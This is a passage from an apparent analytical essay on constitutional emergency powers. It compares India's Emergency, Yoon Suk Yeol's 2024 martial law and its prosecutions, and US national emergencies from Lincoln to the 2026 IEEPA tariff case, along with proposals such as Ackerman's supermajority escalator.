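The requirement of a written cabinet decision is the most unusual of these changes, because it limits how few people within the executive can make the decision. The amendment took a rule that Gandhi had been able to waive and put it in the constitution, where a prime minister can't waive it. It also defines the cabinet as the prime minister and the ministers of cabinet rank, so a private circle of advisers does not count. The president now has a simple test, because he may not sign a proclamation without the written decision.

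This probably would not have stopped Gandhi. A prime minister chooses cabinet members and can dismiss them, and in 1975 the cabinet approved the proclamation in about half an hour with hardly a question. Its members might have been bolder if they had met before the arrests rather than after. If they had met on the evening of 25 June, about fifteen more people would at least have known about the plan while there was still time to object, resign or warn somebody.

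The rule also covers only the proclamation, so a cabinet could follow it and then let someone like Sanjay run the emergency. The parts of the amendment that restored the courts' power to protect liberty would probably do more for his victims.

Section 3 of the amendment, which would have tightened the rules on detention without trial in ordinary times, never came into force. The list of commencement dates for Parliament's Act omits it. Successive governments of different parties have left it that way, keeping a power that had been used against Janata's own leaders. No government has proclaimed a national emergency since 1977, which is encouraging but also means that the new rules are untested.

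### Yoon's five-minute cabinet meeting

South Korea's constitution already required the cabinet to deliberate before a president declared martial law, and the prime minister and the relevant ministers had to sign the document. The requirement was weaker than India's, because the president had to hear the ministers but did not need their agreement.

Yoon, a conservative former prosecutor, became president in 2022 and faced an opposition-controlled National Assembly. By late 2024 the opposition had proposed 22 impeachments of officials and was cutting his budget. He planned martial law with very few people, chiefly his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun. Kim had attended the same high school as Yoon and the interior minister, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sang-min, who spoke with 'Chungam senior' Kim Yong-hyun*.

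How long Yoon's group had been planning is disputed. Cho Eun-suk, the special counsel who prosecuted Yoon, alleged that the scheme began before October 2023. Newsday reported that he also accused the group of removing an earlier defence minister who opposed the plan and of placing associates in key military posts. The court that convicted Yoon thought the plan was not very sophisticated, which is a little hard to reconcile with more than a year of preparation.

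On the night of 3 December 2024, Yoon called some of his ministers to his office. The Asia Business Daily's *No Summary of Remarks in Yongsan 'Martial Law' Cabinet Meeting Minutes Received* reports that the official record shows a meeting from 10:17 to 10:22 p.m. with eleven people present, including Yoon, and contains no remarks by anyone. The officials who normally take the minutes were not there. The proposal before the ministers was to declare martial law from 10 p.m., seventeen minutes before the meeting began.

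Prime Minister Han Duck-soo later said all the ministers had expressed opposition or concern. But only two, the finance and foreign ministers, openly objected in front of Yoon, according to The Korea Times' *Cabinet members felt frozen with fear, unable to stop Yoon's martial law* (2025). Others told colleagues afterwards they had been afraid, and one had wondered whether soldiers would seize his home.

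In July 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence against Yoon, partly for violating cabinet ministers' right to deliberate. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim Tong-hyung, 2026) reports that the lower court had counted nine ministers whom Yoon failed to call to the meeting or told too late.

Han's own case concerned whether he had helped Yoon by proposing that enough ministers attend the meeting to make a quorum. He was sentenced to 23 years in prison at his first trial and 15 on appeal. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned part of the appeal judgment and sent the case back, but upheld other convictions. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*, the majority thought that the meeting was little more than a formality and could not have constrained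 Yoon, so calling it did not prove that Han wanted to subvert the constitution. Three justices dissented, reasoning that Han had foreseen that the meeting would serve as a pretext and had done nothing except secure the quorum.

The majority perhaps underrates the importance of the quorum, even if it is right about Han's intentions. Yoon went on television as soon as he had a quorum, which suggests he thought he needed one. If ministers had stayed away, they might have delayed him and would certainly have left him with less legal cover.

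### The decree and the Assembly's vote

Yoon announced martial law on live television at about 10:30 p.m. and said that he was protecting the country from North Korean communists and "antistate forces". It was the first martial law since 1980, according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. The army's chief of staff, whom Yoon had made martial law commander, then issued a decree with these main terms:

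- It banned all activity by the National Assembly, local councils and political parties, along with rallies and strikes.
- It put news organisations under military control.
- Trainee doctors who had walked out months earlier had to return to work within 48 hours, an order that caused a dispute of its own, as The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over Martial Law Proclamation* describes.
- Soldiers and police could arrest violators without a warrant.

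Article 77 of the constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law by a majority of all its members, and the president must comply. The Assembly then had 300 members, so 151 votes were enough. The constitution gives the president no power to suspend the Assembly, even under martial law. Yoon could keep martial law in place only if the Assembly's members failed to meet.

He tried to prevent them. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the verdict that later removed him, gives the Constitutional Court's findings. Yoon telephoned the national police chief six times, and the police sealed off the Assembly. Soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke windows to enter the main building. Yoon told the special forces commander to "break down the doors" and drag out the people inside. Kim had the military's counterintelligence chief look for fourteen people, including the speaker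 and the party leaders, so that they could be arrested if necessary. Other troops entered the National Election Commission and filmed its computers.

Many members got in anyway, some by climbing over the wall, while staff and citizens blocked the soldiers. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present voted against martial law (Son, 2024, *South Korean President Yoon declares end to martial law after six-hour chaos*). Eighteen of them were from Yoon's own party. Yoon gave way more than three hours later, and the cabinet lifted martial law in a two-minute meeting.

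### Removal and trials

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December by 204 votes to 85. A first attempt had failed a week earlier because most of his party stayed away. The Constitutional Court had to confirm the decision, and Cha and Kim noted in *The Next Critical Step in South Korea’s Impeachment* that it had three empty seats. Two new judges joined before the verdict, and all eight judges voted to remove him on 4 April 2025.

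Yoon argued that declaring martial law was a political act that no court could review, and that he had meant it only as a warning to the opposition. The judges rejected both claims. They held that martial law needs an actual crisis that requires soldiers to control, and they found none. The Assembly had not yet voted on the budget, only two of the impeachment cases were still pending, and Yoon had legal ways to resist the laws he disliked. Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, stresses the court's view that a president's subjective sense of crisis is not enough. The court reviewed Yoon's decision and dismissed him for it four months after he made it, contrary to Schmitt's view that whoever decides on the exception is beyond the law's control.

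In February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The decisive act was sending troops to stop the Assembly from working, not the unlawful declaration of martial law in itself. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the presiding judge worried that treating an unlawful declaration alone as insurrection would deter a president from commanding the army against a real threat. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that Kim received 30 years and the former national police chief 12, and that the judges acquitted two other defendants because there was not enough proof that they knew of and shared the aim.

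The life sentence is under appeal. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). By early December 2026, Yoon was also appealing a 30-year sentence for sending military drones towards Pyongyang in October 2024, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. The Korea Times also reported that another special counsel reopened parts of the investigation and indicted 58 people, including Yoon, between February and August 2026.

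### Why one emergency lasted and the other did not

Differences in the constitutions explain part of the contrast. South Korea's Assembly could end martial law by a vote that bound the president, while India's Parliament could only refuse to approve the proclamation and let it lapse after two months. But Gandhi's party controlled Parliament, while Yoon's opponents controlled the Assembly, so the Lok Sabha would have kept the Emergency going even under a rule like South Korea's Article 77. In a parliamentary system, the prime minister normally has a majority in the lower house, which is a good reason for India's two-thirds rule.

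The Assembly's majority could not have voted down martial law if its members had been in jail. In India, the police arrested opposition leaders before most people knew about the emergency, and the power cut kept the news out of the papers. Yoon announced martial law to the whole country first, and his helicopters reached the Assembly more than an hour after he began speaking. By then, members were on their way and crowds were filming the soldiers. A better organised president could have sent the troops before making the announcement. The vote passed with 39 more votes than it needed, which isn't a wide margin when police are turning people away at the gates.

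The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Narayan had asked the Indian police for something similar in 1975. Gandhi cited his appeal as a reason for the Emergency, and her police and civil servants obeyed their orders. South Korea's soldiers had grown up knowing that the army killed hundreds of protesters in Gwangju in 1980 and that courts later convicted the generals responsible. Some of the restraint may also have come from the leadership. The trial court counted efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force in Yoon's favour in sentencing him.

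Secrecy may have hurt Yoon as well. Enforcing an emergency takes thousands of people, and he told so few about the plan that most of the officers who had to carry it out learned of it that night, which left no time to persuade them. Gandhi's circle was just as small, but she had a disciplined party, loyal state governments and detention laws that officials already knew how to use.

Courts did not decide the outcome on the night in either country, but they mattered more afterwards. In *ADM Jabalpur*, India's Supreme Court told officials that nobody could challenge the detentions they ordered. In South Korea, the National Assembly voted long before any judge could act, but judges have since told officers and ministers that they may go to prison for obeying a president.

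### Approval in place of a veto

In July 2025 South Korea changed its Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). A president who declares martial law must also send the Assembly the minutes of the cabinet meeting, as The Asia Business Daily's *Attempts to Trample the National Assembly with Military Boots* explains. Yoon would have had no minutes to send. The ban on entry may not deter a president who is willing to order troops into parliament.

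Woo Won-shik, the speaker in 2024, wanted a deeper change. He argued at a press conference, reported in *Assembly speaker vows to reform 'outdated' Constitution with local election referendum* (Lee Soo-jung, 2026), that Article 77 had itself made the Assembly a target. Martial law continues until the Assembly votes against it, so a president can succeed just by keeping the members out. Six parties proposed to reverse this, so that martial law would end if the Assembly rejected it or failed to approve it within 48 hours. A president who kept the members out would then block the approval he needed. Two days is still a long time, and soldiers would have to recognise that the deadline had passed, but that would be easier for them to check than who controls the chamber.

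The bill needed 191 votes in an Assembly that by then had 286 members. Yoon's former party boycotted the vote on 7 May 2026 and threatened a filibuster the next day, so Woo dropped the vote (The Straits Times, *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*). Woo's successor, Cho Jeong-sik, said in November that the Assembly would lead a new attempt to revise the constitution (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*). At the same time, he had to promise that the changes would not let the current president, Lee Jae-myung, serve a consecutive term.

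## National emergencies in the United States, from 1861 to today

The United States Constitution has no general emergency clause. Its drafters expected the government to meet wars and rebellions mostly through its normal procedures, with Congress in the lead. According to *The Constitution and Emergencies* (2023), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, only one clause grants extraordinary power in a crisis. It allows the government to suspend habeas corpus, the court order that makes a jailer justify a detention, during a rebellion or invasion. When Pennsylvania farmers took up arms against a whiskey tax in 1794, President George Washington called out the militia under a law, limited to two years, that first required a judge to certify that ordinary law enforcement could not cope.

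Today a president can declare an emergency alone and renew it every year indefinitely. Temporary war powers took more than a century to become this standing system.

### Lincoln and the courts

The Civil War began in April 1861, when Congress was not in session. President Abraham Lincoln summoned it for 4 July, eleven weeks later. In the meantime he blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and spent money that Congress had not authorised. He also let his generals suspend habeas corpus along the railway between Philadelphia and Washington, after Marylanders had burned bridges to keep troops from reaching the capital.

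The army arrested John Merryman, a militia officer, for burning some of those bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general in charge to bring him to court, and the general refused. In *Ex parte Merryman* (1861), Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, because the Constitution's suspension clause is in the article on Congress's powers. Lincoln ignored the ruling, and the army held Merryman in a fort until July.

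Lincoln told Congress that he had taken emergency measures, "whether strictly legal or not," and trusted it to ratify them. Congress approved his military orders in August 1861 and passed its own law on habeas corpus in 1863. Lincoln's approach was close to the open admission and later ratification that Oren Gross recommends, but he never quite conceded that he had broken the law.

The Supreme Court was more helpful to Lincoln than Taney had been. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the owners of ships seized in the blockade argued that a blockade was lawful only during a war, and that a war did not exist until Congress declared it. The Court rejected this argument five to four, holding that a president who faces an armed attack must respond without waiting for Congress.

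The Court ruled against the government in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), after the war ended. A military commission had sentenced Lambdin Milligan, a civilian in Indiana, to hang for conspiring to help the Confederacy. The justices ordered his release, and the majority held that the army could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open. Justice David Davis, an old friend of Lincoln's, admitted in the majority opinion that nobody could have considered the question calmly during the war.

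### A war statute in peacetime

President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country in March 1933, two days after he took office, to stop frightened depositors from emptying them. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a First World War law that let the president control gold, currency and foreign exchange. His authority to use the law for a domestic bank panic fifteen years after the war was doubtful.

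Three days later, Congress hurriedly passed the Emergency Banking Act, which approved what Roosevelt had done and extended the 1917 law to any national emergency a president declared. Presidents could now use the law's wartime powers in peacetime. The bank closure worked well. Sound banks began to reopen within a week, and people put their money back. But neither Roosevelt nor the presidents who followed him ended the emergency.

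### Internment and *Korematsu*

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt authorised military commanders to exclude anyone they chose from areas they named. The order did not mention Japanese Americans, but Lieutenant General John DeWitt used it to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. The government held about 120,000 people, roughly two-thirds of them citizens, in inland camps. Attorney General Francis Biddle had opposed the removal but gave way to the War Department. A few officers and officials made the decisive choices, and Congress then made it a crime to disobey the military's orders.

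Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, was convicted for staying in his home town. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six to three because the army had judged the exclusion necessary. Justice Robert Jackson argued in dissent that a military order would end with the war, but a ruling that approved it would remain "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. On the same day, the Court held in a separate case that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal. The army had announced the end of the exclusion the day before.

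Unlike the British judges in *Liversidge v Anderson*, the American judges heard the government's reasons, but some of those reasons were false. In 1983 a judge threw out Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted DeWitt. Congress apologised in 1988 and gave each survivor $20,000.

### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

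In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that the army could not do without steel. No statute gave him this power, and Congress had rejected a proposal to grant it five years earlier. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Truman returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

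Jackson, who had been Roosevelt's attorney general, wrote a separate opinion that later courts have relied on more than the main one. He sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has decided:

1. When the president acts with Congress's authorisation, his power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and everything Congress can delegate to him.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he can rely only on his own. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend more on events than on legal theory.
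3. When he acts against Congress's will, his power is at its lowest. He can win only if the constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

Truman's seizure belonged in the third category. Jackson feared that recognising an unwritten emergency power would encourage presidents to find emergencies. He cited Weimar Germany, where governments had suspended rights more than 250 times in thirteen years. He thought Britain had managed well in the war because Parliament kept control of the powers it granted. He concluded that emergency powers were compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controlled them.

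But Jackson's scheme gives presidents a strong reason to look for a statute. If Congress has already passed a law that grants a power in any declared emergency, a president can move into the first category by declaring an emergency. Congress had been passing such laws for decades.

### Four forgotten emergencies

Congress began to investigate emergency laws because of the Vietnam War. In 1970, after President Richard Nixon sent troops into Cambodia without congressional approval, Senator Frank Church tried to cut off funding for the operation. *National Emergencies*, a paper by the business research group The Conference Board, recounts that the defence secretary warned that the Pentagon could pay for it anyway. He cited a Civil War-era law that let the cavalry buy feed for its horses if money ran out while Congress was not in session.

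In 1973 a Senate committee led by Church and the Republican Charles Mathias reported that four emergencies were still in force. They were Roosevelt's from the bank crisis of 1933, Truman's from the Korean War, and two of Nixon's, over a postal strike in 1970 and a balance-of-payments problem in 1971. The country had been in a formal state of emergency for forty years. Presidents had also used old declarations for new purposes. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson cited Truman's Korean emergency to restrict American companies' investments abroad, in order to protect the dollar.

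The committee counted about 470 laws that gave presidents special powers in an emergency. In a passage quoted by the Heritage Foundation, the committee concluded that together these laws gave presidents enough power "to rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes".

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that presidents held under the old emergencies and created a procedure for declaring new emergencies. A president has to publish the declaration and name the laws he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, and each chamber of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending it.

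The Act had two large gaps. No law defines "emergency", as WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* points out, so in practice the president decides what counts as one. He also does not have to consult anybody before declaring one, whereas the leaders of India and South Korea must involve their cabinets.

The yearly expiry is also weaker than a true sunset clause, because the president can renew the emergency himself by publishing a notice.

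In 1977 Congress limited the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and put a narrower set of its peacetime powers into a new law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). A president can use IEEPA to freeze foreign assets and to regulate or block foreign transactions, but only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. A House committee said at the time that emergencies were by nature "rare and brief".

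### How *Chadha* reversed the vote

Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, but an immigration judge let him remain. In 1975 the House of Representatives voted to overrule the judge, as immigration law allowed. The Supreme Court struck down such one-chamber vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). It held that Congress is making law when it changes people's legal rights, so both chambers must agree and the president must have the chance to veto the result.

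The case had nothing to do with emergencies, but the National Emergencies Act had the same defect, because it let a majority in each chamber end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1985 Congress replaced that procedure with a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any other bill. An attempt to end an emergency now works like this:

1. A majority in each chamber votes to end the emergency.
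2. The resolution goes to the president who declared it, and he vetoes it.
3. Congress can override him only with two-thirds of each chamber, which means 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives if everyone votes.
4. If he keeps 34 senators or 146 representatives on his side, the emergency continues.

Before *Chadha*, a president needed the support of about half of one chamber to keep an emergency going, but now needs only slightly more than a third.

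In 2019, Congress refused President Donald Trump most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency and took billions of dollars from military construction. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended it. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell well short of two-thirds.

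Congress has used a resolution to end only one emergency declared under the National Emergencies Act, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023. President Joe Biden opposed the resolution but signed it.

*Chadha* only partly explains this record. Until the border wall dispute, the Heritage Foundation notes, Congress ignored its duty to review emergencies every six months. A majority can also use its chamber's rules to avoid a vote. In March 2025 the House decided that no day in the rest of its session would count as a calendar day for ending the emergencies Trump had declared on 1 February, so the deadline for a vote never arrived.

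Congress could get around *Chadha* by making emergencies expire unless it approves them. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill, would have ended any new emergency after 30 days unless both chambers voted to continue it, and would then have required their approval every year, according to Protect Democracy. The president could not have stopped an emergency from expiring this way, because Congress would not have had to pass anything that he could veto. Committees in both chambers approved versions of the bill in 2024 with a single vote against. But by May 2026 nobody had reintroduced it in the new Congress, according to *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026), an article by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns for such a law.

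### The emergencies in force today

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Going by the renewals it records, 47 were clearly still in force, and several others probably were. An exact count is difficult because some emergencies have no recorded renewal or ending. An emergency declared over Iran in 1995 technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House published the renewal late.

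President Jimmy Carter declared the oldest national emergency still in effect on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have kept renewing the emergency. Trump's renewal in November 2025 extended it to November 2026, its 47th anniversary.

The Conference Board counted 52 national emergencies in June 2025, and all but three involved the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Most exist to support sanctions, such as freezing the assets of foreign officials or suspected terrorists. Congress could have passed ordinary sanctions laws instead, and in many cases it probably would have. But old declarations remain available for other uses. President George W. Bush declared an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and his successor, Barack Obama, later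 used it to get around spending limits on a naval base in Bahrain.

Biden also relied on an earlier president's emergency. He used Trump's Covid-19 declaration to try to cancel hundreds of billions of dollars in student debt, under a law that Congress had passed to help soldiers. The Supreme Court blocked the plan in 2023.

### Force and detention after 2001

On 14 September 2001, Congress authorised the president, separately from the emergency declaration, to use force against anyone he determined had carried out or aided the 11 September attacks, or had sheltered those responsible. Only one member of Congress voted no. The authorisation has no end date and names no country or group, so presidents have used it on several continents, including against the Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001. It was still in force more than two decades later, as Rozenshtein (2025) notes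 in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*.

A very small group made some of the most important decisions under the national emergency declared after the September 11 attacks. In November 2001, President George W. Bush signed an order that let military commissions try foreign terrorism suspects. Barton Gellman and Jo Becker reported in The Washington Post in 2007 that Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer had drafted the order, that Cheney had taken it to Bush himself, and that Secretary of State Colin Powell had learned about it from television.

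The Supreme Court gradually limited what the government could do with prisoners. Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, was held in a navy jail without charge and, at first, without a lawyer. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court held that the 2001 authorisation allowed his detention, but that he must be able to contest the facts before a neutral decision-maker. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a state of war was "not a blank check for the President". The government released Hamdi to Saudi Arabia soon afterwards, without giving him a hearing.

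*Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) went further because the Court overruled Congress as well as the president. Congress had passed a law that barred foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba, from seeking habeas corpus. The Court struck this down five to four. Later that year a judge found the evidence against Lakhdar Boumediene too weak and ordered his release. Bosnian police had handed him over to the United States in January 2002, and he spent more than seven years at Guantánamo.

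### Emergency orders since 2025

Trump has used emergency powers far more often in his second term than other recent presidents. In June 2025 the Associated Press found that 30 of his first 150 executive orders cited an emergency power or authority, according to ABC News' *The 911 presidency*. He had invoked IEEPA 21 times in less than five months, as often as Obama did in his whole first term. By June 2026 he had declared eleven new emergencies, as many as Biden declared in four years. Their subjects include the Mexican border, energy, drug cartels, the International Criminal Court, trade deficits, a dispute with Brazil, Venezuelan oil money and Cuba.

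Some of President Trump's actions did not need a declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. He used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to a gang. He claimed in the order that Venezuela's government was working with the gang, a conclusion that American intelligence officials had not reached. In April 2025 the Supreme Court held that people facing removal under the 1798 law must get notice and a chance to challenge their removal in court.

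The White House said Trump was using his powers to fix disasters he had inherited. Vice President JD Vance argued that foreign governments were threatening to cut off critical supplies such as drug ingredients, and that this was by definition an emergency. Dependence on foreign drug ingredients may well be dangerous, but it built up over decades, and Congress had plenty of time to legislate. John Yoo, who argued for broad presidential power as a lawyer in the Bush administration, told the Associated Press that presidents now use emergencies "to step into a political gap because Congress chooses not to act".

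### The tariff case

No president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs before 2025. That February, Trump used it to tax imports from Canada, Mexico and China, citing an emergency over illegal drugs. In April he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and announced tariffs on nearly every country. The rates reached 25 percent for Canada and Mexico and 145 percent for some Chinese goods, with a minimum of 10 percent for the rest of the world, according to the American Society of International Law.

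On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains the reasoning. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports, but none of the eight other verbs used with it, such as "block" and "prohibit", lets him raise money. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The constitution also forbids taxes on exports, which IEEPA covers as well as imports, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

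The government had argued that a president who may ban imports must also be able to take milder measures, such as taxing them. The majority answered that the power to impose tariffs is different in kind because tariffs raise revenue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, thought that tariffs were an ordinary way of controlling imports and that Congress knew this when it passed IEEPA.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to rely on the major questions doctrine as well, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for actions of great economic or political importance. Three of them, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, did so, while the other three thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who sided with Roberts, warned that without that doctrine, powers given to the executive "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". *Chadha*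 makes that warning more serious, because Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority with the president's signature but usually needs two-thirds to take it back.

Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs the same day but left the underlying emergencies in force, according to Mondaq's *Importers Continue To Eye IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. He also imposed a 10 percent surcharge on most imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which nobody had used for tariffs before. Section 122 caps such a surcharge at 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extends it, so this one was due to end on 24 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs; Temporary Section 122 Surcharge Now Applies* (2026) explains. Government lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that Section 122 had no obvious application to trade deficits. The surcharge was legally doubtful, but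 its rate and duration were limited in ways that Trump had not accepted under IEEPA.

The ruling did not address refunds. In March the Court of International Trade, which handles customs disputes, held that every importer who had paid the tariffs was entitled to a refund. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, puts the total at $166 billion. The government had paid back more than $115 billion by August, but it wanted to limit refunds to importers who had sued. On 10 November lawyers in a class action asked the court to order automatic refunds for all the importers, who number more than 330,000.

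The Court did not decide whether a trade deficit that had lasted for decades was an emergency, or whether a president could use IEEPA to impose import quotas. A future president could therefore declare the same emergency and choose a different measure.

### Can law bind a president in a crisis?

Posner and Vermeule, the law professors who draw on Schmitt, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that the main restraint on a president in a crisis is politics, and that law does very little. In their view, legislators and judges know they lack the information and speed to manage an emergency, so Congress passes broad grants of power, as it did in September 2001 and in the financial crisis of 2008, and courts defer until the danger has passed. They think stricter statutes would not help, because legislators and judges would waive or reinterpret them under pressure.

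Posner and Vermeule argue that a president cannot do as he pleases, because he needs public support, money from Congress and the cooperation of officials, and he loses all of these if people stop trusting him. He therefore has reasons to accept limits voluntarily. Roosevelt, for instance, put two Republicans in charge of the war and navy departments in 1940 to show that he was not preparing for war for partisan reasons. Posner and Vermeule also think Americans worry too much about dictatorship, since rich and long-established democracies rarely become dictatorships.

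The record of the courts gives their argument considerable support:

| Case | Time from the government's act to the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Merryman* | 3 days | Government loses and ignores the ruling |
| *Prize Cases* | About 2 years | Government wins |
| *Milligan* | About 18 months | Government loses after the war is over |
| *Korematsu* | About 2½ years | Government wins as the exclusion ends |
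| *Youngstown* | 8 weeks | Government loses and obeys |
| *Hamdi* | About 2½ years | Government keeps the power to detain but must allow a challenge |
| *Boumediene* | About 6½ years | Government loses |
| *Learning Resources* | About 1 year | Government loses and ends the tariffs |

*Youngstown* and *Learning Resources* are the best evidence against Posner and Vermeule's view that law does not bind the executive. Posner and Vermeule could answer that Truman was very unpopular by 1952 and that the tariffs were unpopular too, so neither president was in a position to defy the Court. This is plausible, but the effect of unpopularity is hard to separate from the effect of law. In a 2012 review of their book, the legal scholar Richard Pildes argued that obeying the law is one of the main ways presidents keep the public's trust. If voters would punish a president for ignoring a court, the court's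 ruling changes what he can do politically. The government's refunds of more than $115 billion in tariffs also suggest that law constrained it.

A more serious problem is that politics does little to protect unpopular people who lack influence. The plaintiffs who won relatively quickly in these cases were steel companies and importers, who had money and influence. Korematsu and the prisoners at Guantánamo had neither. The removal of Japanese Americans was popular, and the war secretary whose department carried it out was one of the two Republicans Roosevelt had appointed. His appointment may have reassured the majority, but it did not help the people in the camps. The courts failed those people too, but they did eventually free Boumediene, a Guantánamo prisoner whom few voters cared about.

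Political restraint also depends partly on legal rules. Voters can punish a president only if elections take place on time and newspapers can report what he does. Those rules held in the United States even in 1864, when Lincoln went ahead with an election he expected to lose. They failed in India during the Emergency, so public opinion could do little until Indira Gandhi called an election.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

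Bruce Ackerman takes the opposite view, that well-designed law can restrain emergency powers if it does not rely on judges. *The Emergency Constitution*, his 2004 article in The Yale Law Journal, proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator" designed with terrorist attacks in mind. The president could act alone for about a week while Congress met. Congress would then have to vote about every two months to continue the emergency, and the required majority would rise with each renewal until it reached 80 percent.

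In a chamber of 100 members, all of them voting, the numbers would be:

| Vote | Approximate time since the declaration | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 week | 51 | 50 |
| Second | 2 months | 60 | 41 |
| Third | 4 months | 70 | 31 |
| Fourth and later | 6 months, then every 2 months | 80 | 21 |

Suppose the president's party has 55 seats and always votes with him. The party can win the first vote alone, but it needs 5 opposition members for the second, 15 for the third and 25 for the fourth, which is more than half of the opposition. If 64 members support the emergency throughout, it survives the first two votes and ends at the third, after about four months. Under the present rules, 34 senators could keep it going indefinitely.

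The scheme has two clear advantages over the National Emergencies Act. An emergency ends without action by Congress, and the president cannot rely on his own party for long. He also has a reason to share information with the opposition, because he will soon need its votes. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones.

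One objection is that the required majority rises over time even if the danger has not eased. If a threat is as serious in the eighth month as in the first, 21 members could still end the emergency, or demand favours for their votes. Ackerman wants emergencies to end by default, and he would expect a threat that serious to persuade 80 members. That may be too optimistic about a Congress as divided as today's. The early votes, by contrast, are too easy to win, because frightened legislators approve almost anything. The Senate passed the 2001 authorisation by 98 to 0, so even the 80 percent rule would not have stopped it.

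David Cole, a law professor and civil liberties lawyer, objected to the detentions Ackerman's scheme would allow during an emergency. The government could hold people for up to about two months without the evidence an ordinary arrest requires, and would compensate the innocent afterwards. Cole thought it was wrong to lock people up without good reason to suspect them, however many legislators had voted for it.

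A government could also avoid the rising majorities by putting the powers it wanted into ordinary law, as Congress did with the Patriot Act of October 2001, which expanded surveillance. Several of its sections were due to expire in 2005, but Congress extended them and made most of them permanent in 2006. Or a president could let one emergency expire and declare another, which would return the required majority to 51 votes. The Brennan Center records a harmless example from June 2012, when Obama declared a new emergency to protect the same Russian uranium assets as one from 2000, which then expired. The scheme would need a rule against declaring the same emergency twice, and somebody would have to decide when two emergencies were the same.

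Posner and Vermeule object that a majority determined to support the president could change the rules. Ackerman proposed an ordinary statute for the United States because amending the constitution is so difficult, but Congress can repeal a statute by a simple majority if the president signs the repeal. It might not even need to repeal the statute. In 2025, the House avoided a deadline in the National Emergencies Act by voting that days would not count toward it.

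## How long emergency powers last: evidence across countries

Britain gave up most of its wartime powers within nine years, while American presidents still renew an emergency declared in 1979. A few famous cases cannot show which outcome is more common, so researchers have begun to compare hundreds of emergencies in dozens of countries. Most of these researchers study how emergencies affect democracy and rights, and few measure how long the powers last.

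### Three ways for powers to persist

Emergency powers can outlast a crisis because the government keeps renewing the declaration, because lawmakers copy the powers into ordinary law, or because the agencies and habits that developed under them remain.

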